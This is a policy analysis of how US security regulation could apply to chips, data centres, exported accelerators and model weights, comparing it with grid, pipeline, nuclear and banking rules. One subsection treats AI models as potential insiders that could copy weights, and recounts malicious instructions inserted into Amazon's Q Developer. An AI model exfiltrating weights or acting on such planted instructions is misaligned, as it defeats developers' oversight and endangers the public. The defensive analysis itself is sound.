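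An older bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, is aimed more directly at theft. Gottheimer and three colleagues from both parties introduced it in June 2025 (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). It would require the NSA to write a security playbook for AI developers and data centres. The playbook would identify what would do most harm if stolen, including weights, and consider when the government might need to build highly secure AI systems of its own. The bill creates no new rules or enforcement powers (congress.wiki, 2025), so it falls under RAND's lightest design.

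The AI Kill Switch Act, another 2026 bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act, also from 2026, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Like RAND's second design, it uses federal purchasing, but it excludes products by country of origin and would set no security standard for American developers.

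### Prospects in the next Congress

Proposals for federal security standards go back at least to a 2024 Senate bill, published on GovInfo, which contained a section on cybersecurity for frontier developers. That bill lapsed when its Congress ended. The 2025 and 2026 bills will also lapse if Congress does not pass them before 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

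Senate leaders tried to agree on a wider law in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that they discussed letting the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care. Part of the draft would have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged senators to have the government, not the companies, set the standards, and to let states go further.

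The talks produced no bill before the November elections. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan, which MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes. Under the plan, which again matches RAND's government-enforced design, the standards agency NIST would write safety standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release.

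Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. But most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules because existing powers were enough. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, if every Democrat voted in favour.

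## Where the comparison with grids and pipelines holds and where it fails

Most proposals for securing AI borrow rules from older industries. How well they would work depends on why governments and industries wrote those rules and how closely chips and model weights resemble the assets those rules protect.

### Three reasons for security rules

Mitch and colleagues found three reasons behind the American regimes they compared. The first is that in a closely connected system, one careless company can harm all the others. This explains the grid standards and the payment card rules, which the card industry wrote after widespread fraud. The second is catastrophic harm to outsiders. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a regulated chemical site, and an owner may spend too little on preventing a disaster because it would bear only part of the cost. The third is sensitive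 data, such as patients' records or government secrets. Companies that want to handle government secrets must accept the security rules that come with them.

Chip factories fit the weak-link reason best. A long halt at TSMC, or at one of the three big memory makers, would delay accelerators for almost everyone. But a chipmaker loses sales when its plant stops, so it already has a strong incentive to keep intruders out. Security rules can also do little about other causes of a halt, such as an earthquake or a blockade.

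The comparison fits exported accelerators less well, because all three reasons depend on the owner wanting to keep the asset out of the wrong hands. A shell company that buys chips to ship them to China intends the diversion, so a duty to protect its systems will not help.

The case for regulating the security of model weights rests mainly on harm to outsiders. Suppose better security would cost a developer $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business, the extra security would save it an average of $80 million a year, so the developer has no commercial reason to buy it. If the theft would also do $10 billion of damage to other people, the average saving to society would be $480 million a year, and the spending would be worthwhile. But nobody can estimate the damage to others well. If it were only $1 billion,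 the total saving would be $120 million a year, which is less than the security would cost.

The weak-link reason also applies to weights. Mitch and colleagues worry that developers will neglect security if they think their rivals do, and that one company's negligence could damage trust in the whole industry. More directly, if four American companies have models of similar ability, a foreign intelligence service needs to steal only one, so the fourth company could let the capability out even if the other three spent heavily on security.

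Sensitive data matters because government agencies now rely on these models. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), the US military has used AI tools on classified data to help with targeting in Iran, and the CIA has used AI to write an intelligence report autonomously. Someone who altered such a model could mislead its users. Federal approval of cloud services covers only part of this risk. Mitch and colleagues point out that developers can offer models to agencies through approved clouds without applying the same controls to their own development networks, where an intruder could alter a model before it reaches an agency.

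### Outages and copies

Drivers noticed the Colonial Pipeline shutdown within days, and the line restarted in less than a week. An AI data centre can fail in much the same way. It stands in one place, its operator can repair it, and customers notice when it goes down. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that losing even 0.1% of the data packets on an AI cluster's network can stall a training run. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and an attack on one of the large power transformers that serve them could shut down a site for months.

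Copying a model causes no outage, so the theft can go unnoticed. Intruders in infrastructure can also go unnoticed, as the Volt Typhoon hackers did for years. The main difference is that a utility can shut out an intruder it finds and still control its grid, while a thief shut out of a developer's network still has the model.

Rules for stolen data are therefore a closer match than rules for the grid, but even they often assume that the victim can limit the damage. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, but a developer can't disable a thief's copy of its model by withdrawing the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and the same is true of stolen models.

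A stolen model loses value with time. In June 2026 the best open-weight model was only about six months behind American ones, so a thief might gain no more than six months over someone who waited for an open model. But six months can matter a great deal. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, whereas models a year earlier had found fewer than a hundred. A thief with such a model could start exploiting flaws while hospitals and utilities were still patching them.

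Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments should rely less on keeping models out of the wrong hands, which is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. It recommends investing in resilience, which spreads defences across society. Resilience would still help after a theft, when security at the developer no longer can. But it depends on thousands of hospitals, water companies and small utilities, many of which already struggle to meet security rules, so there is good reason to protect the weights in the meantime.

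### One regulator or many

The Colonial Pipeline lies entirely within the United States, under one security regulator. The high-voltage grid crosses into Canada, but the two countries can agree on common standards because a failure on either side can black out the other. The United States and Taiwan also share an interest in keeping TSMC's plants running, but the United States and China have no shared interest in keeping accelerators out of China.

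The US government can influence foreign companies that need American technology, which is how it stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. It has less power over suppliers further back in the supply chain. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to China's restrictions on gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, and warns that a hostile supplier could ship materials with slight impurities that would ruin much of a factory's output. A chipmaker can test for impurities, but it may not be able to make a foreign refinery accept an inspection. The comparison with grids holds here, because utilities have the same problem with large vendors under CIP-013.

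Location also limits how well a security rule can protect a building. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. An American rule could require Amazon to keep backup capacity elsewhere, but it could not have stopped the attack.

Weights are easier to regulate than chips before a theft and much harder afterwards. A few known companies hold the most capable unpublished models, and governments can inspect those companies. Once a copy reaches a hostile country, those governments can't control it through inspections or fines.

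### Who pays for security

Most large utilities can recover their security costs from customers who have no other grid to switch to. AI developers compete for customers, and security measures slow their work as well as costing money. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier companies who described a lax approach to security, driven by a desire not to slow progress.

Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect a model that cost them billions of dollars, and the largest can afford good engineers. A small municipal utility is in a much worse position. These commercial motives probably help explain why the leading developers reached around SL3 without a specific legal duty to do so. They are a weaker reason to pay for SL4 or SL5, because much of the benefit of stopping a foreign state goes to the public.

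A binding rule would reduce the fear of losing ground to a less careful American rival, but it would not bind Chinese developers. It could also help the largest companies at the expense of small ones. Many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, already say that security rules for classified and defence information make it hard to enter government contracting.

Public money could help fund security, as regulated rates do for utilities. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially, and their specialists ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance. The government already offers defence contractors free security services and could extend them to AI developers. Taxpayers might reasonably object to subsidising some of the world's most valuable companies.

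### Years to write a standard, months to change a model

NERC and FERC took almost three and a half years to strengthen the rules for the grid's low-impact systems. AI models can change far more in a few months, as the jump in Cooling Tower results between March and May 2026 showed.

Voluntary standards can be slow too. The AI Cyber Defense Act, an October 2026 bill, would direct NIST to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, NIST would have 180 days to start working with companies and, once it had established the standards, a year to publish them. The bill sets no deadline for developing them.

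These delays are a good argument against detailed rules that need an industry's consent, but not against all regulation. TSA issued its first pipeline order within weeks of the Colonial attack and later turned to performance-based rules. Mitch and colleagues suggest a comparable requirement for AI developers, to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, stealing or tampering with model weights. A new model would not make that requirement obsolete, and many of the measures for meeting it, such as keeping few copies of the weights and limiting who can access them, also change slowly.

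The definition of who must comply may become outdated sooner. Several laws set a threshold for the number of operations used to train a model, but as training becomes more efficient, a run below the threshold could produce an equally dangerous model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the developer as a company, using a trigger such as its annual spending on AI research or computing. Such rules could also cover secrets that are not part of any one model, and insiders who might sabotage a company's safety systems. The FRONTIER Act's larger duties already depend partly on spending.

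### A few developers instead of thousands of operators

American health privacy rules apply to more than a million organisations, too many for the government to inspect routinely. A regulator of frontier developers would oversee only a handful, so it could inspect every one. It would also be less likely to build up a backlog like FedRAMP's, which led some federal agencies to use cloud services that the programme had not approved.

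The small number of AI developers also causes problems. NERC's voting system depends on many participants, but in a ballot of five developers, any two could block a standard that needed two-thirds support. Mitch and colleagues propose an annual public report on security gaps that leaves out the companies' names, but readers might guess which of so few developers had the problem.

### When the AI system is the intruder

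The grid's incident rules were designed around human attackers, but since the Hugging Face break-in it has been clear that an AI developer must also protect its weights and networks from the models it is running.

Some defences against human insiders also work against AI agents. A company can give each agent only the access it needs, record its actions and require a person to approve the most sensitive ones. The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission systems for agents third in importance. A limit on outgoing data works whether a person or a model is trying to copy the weights. But background checks and the threat of prosecution work only on people.

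Faults are also harder to find and fix in a model than in most equipment. A model can give different answers to the same question, so users may not notice that someone has tampered with it. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. Amazon could correct that software with an update, and a utility can often install a vendor's patch, but Mittelsteadt (2024) points out in *Critical Risks* that repairing a flaw in a model itself may require expensive retraining.

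The comparison with the grid works better for accidents. The grid's standards began as a response to accidental blackouts and now also cover intrusions. AI rules could require a company to contain and report a dangerous failure whatever caused it, but they would need to define such a failure clearly. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* noted in 2024 that it was unclear what counted as an AI incident and whether the existing channels for reporting cyberattacks were sufficient.

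### Is "critical infrastructure" too vague?

Mittelsteadt's main argument, made for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, is that US critical infrastructure policy is too vague to support AI rules. The legal test is whether losing a system would have a "debilitating impact", and officials have applied it so broadly that the chemical sector's profile includes perfume and bookbinding. By the government's figures, three of the 16 sectors account for more than half of the US economy, although such figures may count some activity twice.

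Mittelsteadt accepts that this breadth made sense for its original purpose of sharing information about threats after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but he sees three problems when lawmakers use it for regulation. Officials have little guidance on what to put first, companies cannot tell whether a rule covers them, and a law meant to be narrow can reach much of the economy. For example, he thinks a 2023 Senate bill on AI systems that directly manage or operate critical infrastructure would have covered a driverless taxi, because ride services belong to the transport sector.

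CIRCIA's history supports his complaint about clarity. In September 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the law, *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* (Brown, Brown and White, 2026) still called it a challenge to work out whether a company belongs to a sector.

The grid and pipeline rules largely avoid this problem because they don't rely on the general definition. CIP-002 sorts equipment by measures such as voltage, and TSA chose which pipeline companies would receive its first order. The three state AI laws likewise set thresholds for computing power and revenue. Mittelsteadt's critique is therefore a good reason not to base an AI law on the 16 sectors, but not an argument against rules that specify exactly what they cover. He favours a much shorter list of "systemically important" infrastructure, an idea from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress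 created to advise on cybersecurity.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, by contrast, want the president to make AI a critical infrastructure sector. They apply a framework that CISA proposed, under which a sector must serve a common function, its disruption must cause severe harm, existing rules must leave a gap, and coordination with the government must help. Their evidence of potential harm is strong, because many products depend on a few models and a flaw in one model could affect every product that uses it. The gap in existing rules is less clear. Data centres already count as part of the communications and information technology sectors, as Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, told a House subcommittee. Supporters of a separate sector for space systems made a similar case in 2023 and have not succeeded.

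Designating a developer as critical infrastructure would mainly bring it government help, such as threat intelligence and support after an attack, and would not by itself make it secure its weights. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors under ANCHOR-CI, a programme that began in July 2026. This partly answers Mittelsteadt, because the government could add a frontier developer without creating a new sector.

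Former officials doubt that a new sector would be easy to create or run. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure security at the Department of Homeland Security, expects departments to fight over who leads it. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk management centre, told CyberScoop that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. A commentator named Krell says in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that designating data centres as critical infrastructure will help only if it leads to clear ownership and a workable response plan.

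### Nuclear plants, classified contracts and bank examiners

Other industries may offer better models than grids and pipelines. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that nuclear energy is the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because a rare failure could cause more harm than ordinary compensation could cover. It recommends learning from the nuclear industry's liability rules and safety cases.

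Liability would make a developer pay for harm to others. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to pay for the $10 billion of outside damage would save $480 million a year by spending $200 million, so it would buy the extra security. But it is difficult to prove that a criminal used a particular stolen model, and a large disaster could cost more than the developer could pay.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company has to make the argument, which suits a field where a fixed checklist would soon be out of date. But AI developers have much less evidence about how their systems might fail than reactor operators, who can draw on decades of engineering experience.

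Nuclear regulation also suggests a way to keep track of exported accelerators. Inspectors compare an operator's records with the nuclear material on site, so they can detect missing material even if the operator diverted it. Chips can also be counted, and the Chip Security Act would similarly have companies account for exported chips. This method doesn't work for weights, because an inspector who finds every authorised copy cannot rule out an unauthorised one.

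Rules for classified contracts fit unpublished weights more closely because the rules mainly aim to protect confidentiality. The government grades information by how much damage its disclosure could cause, and contractors need clearance to handle it. People who deliberately disclose it can go to prison. A developer could protect its central store of weights this way. Extending the rules to the whole company would be harder, because it also runs its models for millions of customers and employs many researchers from abroad.

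Bank supervision is designed for companies that are few, large and complicated. US regulators keep teams of examiners at the biggest banks, with access to nonpublic records. Examiners with similar access to AI developers could privately check the developers' security claims. But they would have less evidence to work with than bank examiners, who can compare a bank's capital with its loans and learn from a long history of failures.

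The table applies the three usual duties of infrastructure companies to each kind of AI asset.

| Asset | Protect one's own systems | Vet suppliers | Report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Transfers, but usually under a foreign government's law | Transfers, although some suppliers have no substitute | Transfers, but US agencies may depend on foreign governments for reports |
| AI data centres | Transfers | Transfers | Needs changing: operators should also tell customers whose weights are at risk |
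| Exported accelerators | Needs changing: the owner may be the smuggler, so someone else must check | Needs changing: buyers cannot inspect a sealed chip, so its maker must answer for it | Needs changing: reports should cover missing chips as well as attacks |
| Unpublished weights | Needs changing: the priority is to prevent copying, including by AI agents | Transfers, with cloud companies as the main suppliers | Needs changing: copying alone should trigger a report |
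| Published weights | Fails: the developer no longer controls the copies | Needs changing: users can check a model's origin and test it | Fails: the developer cannot see how people use the copies |
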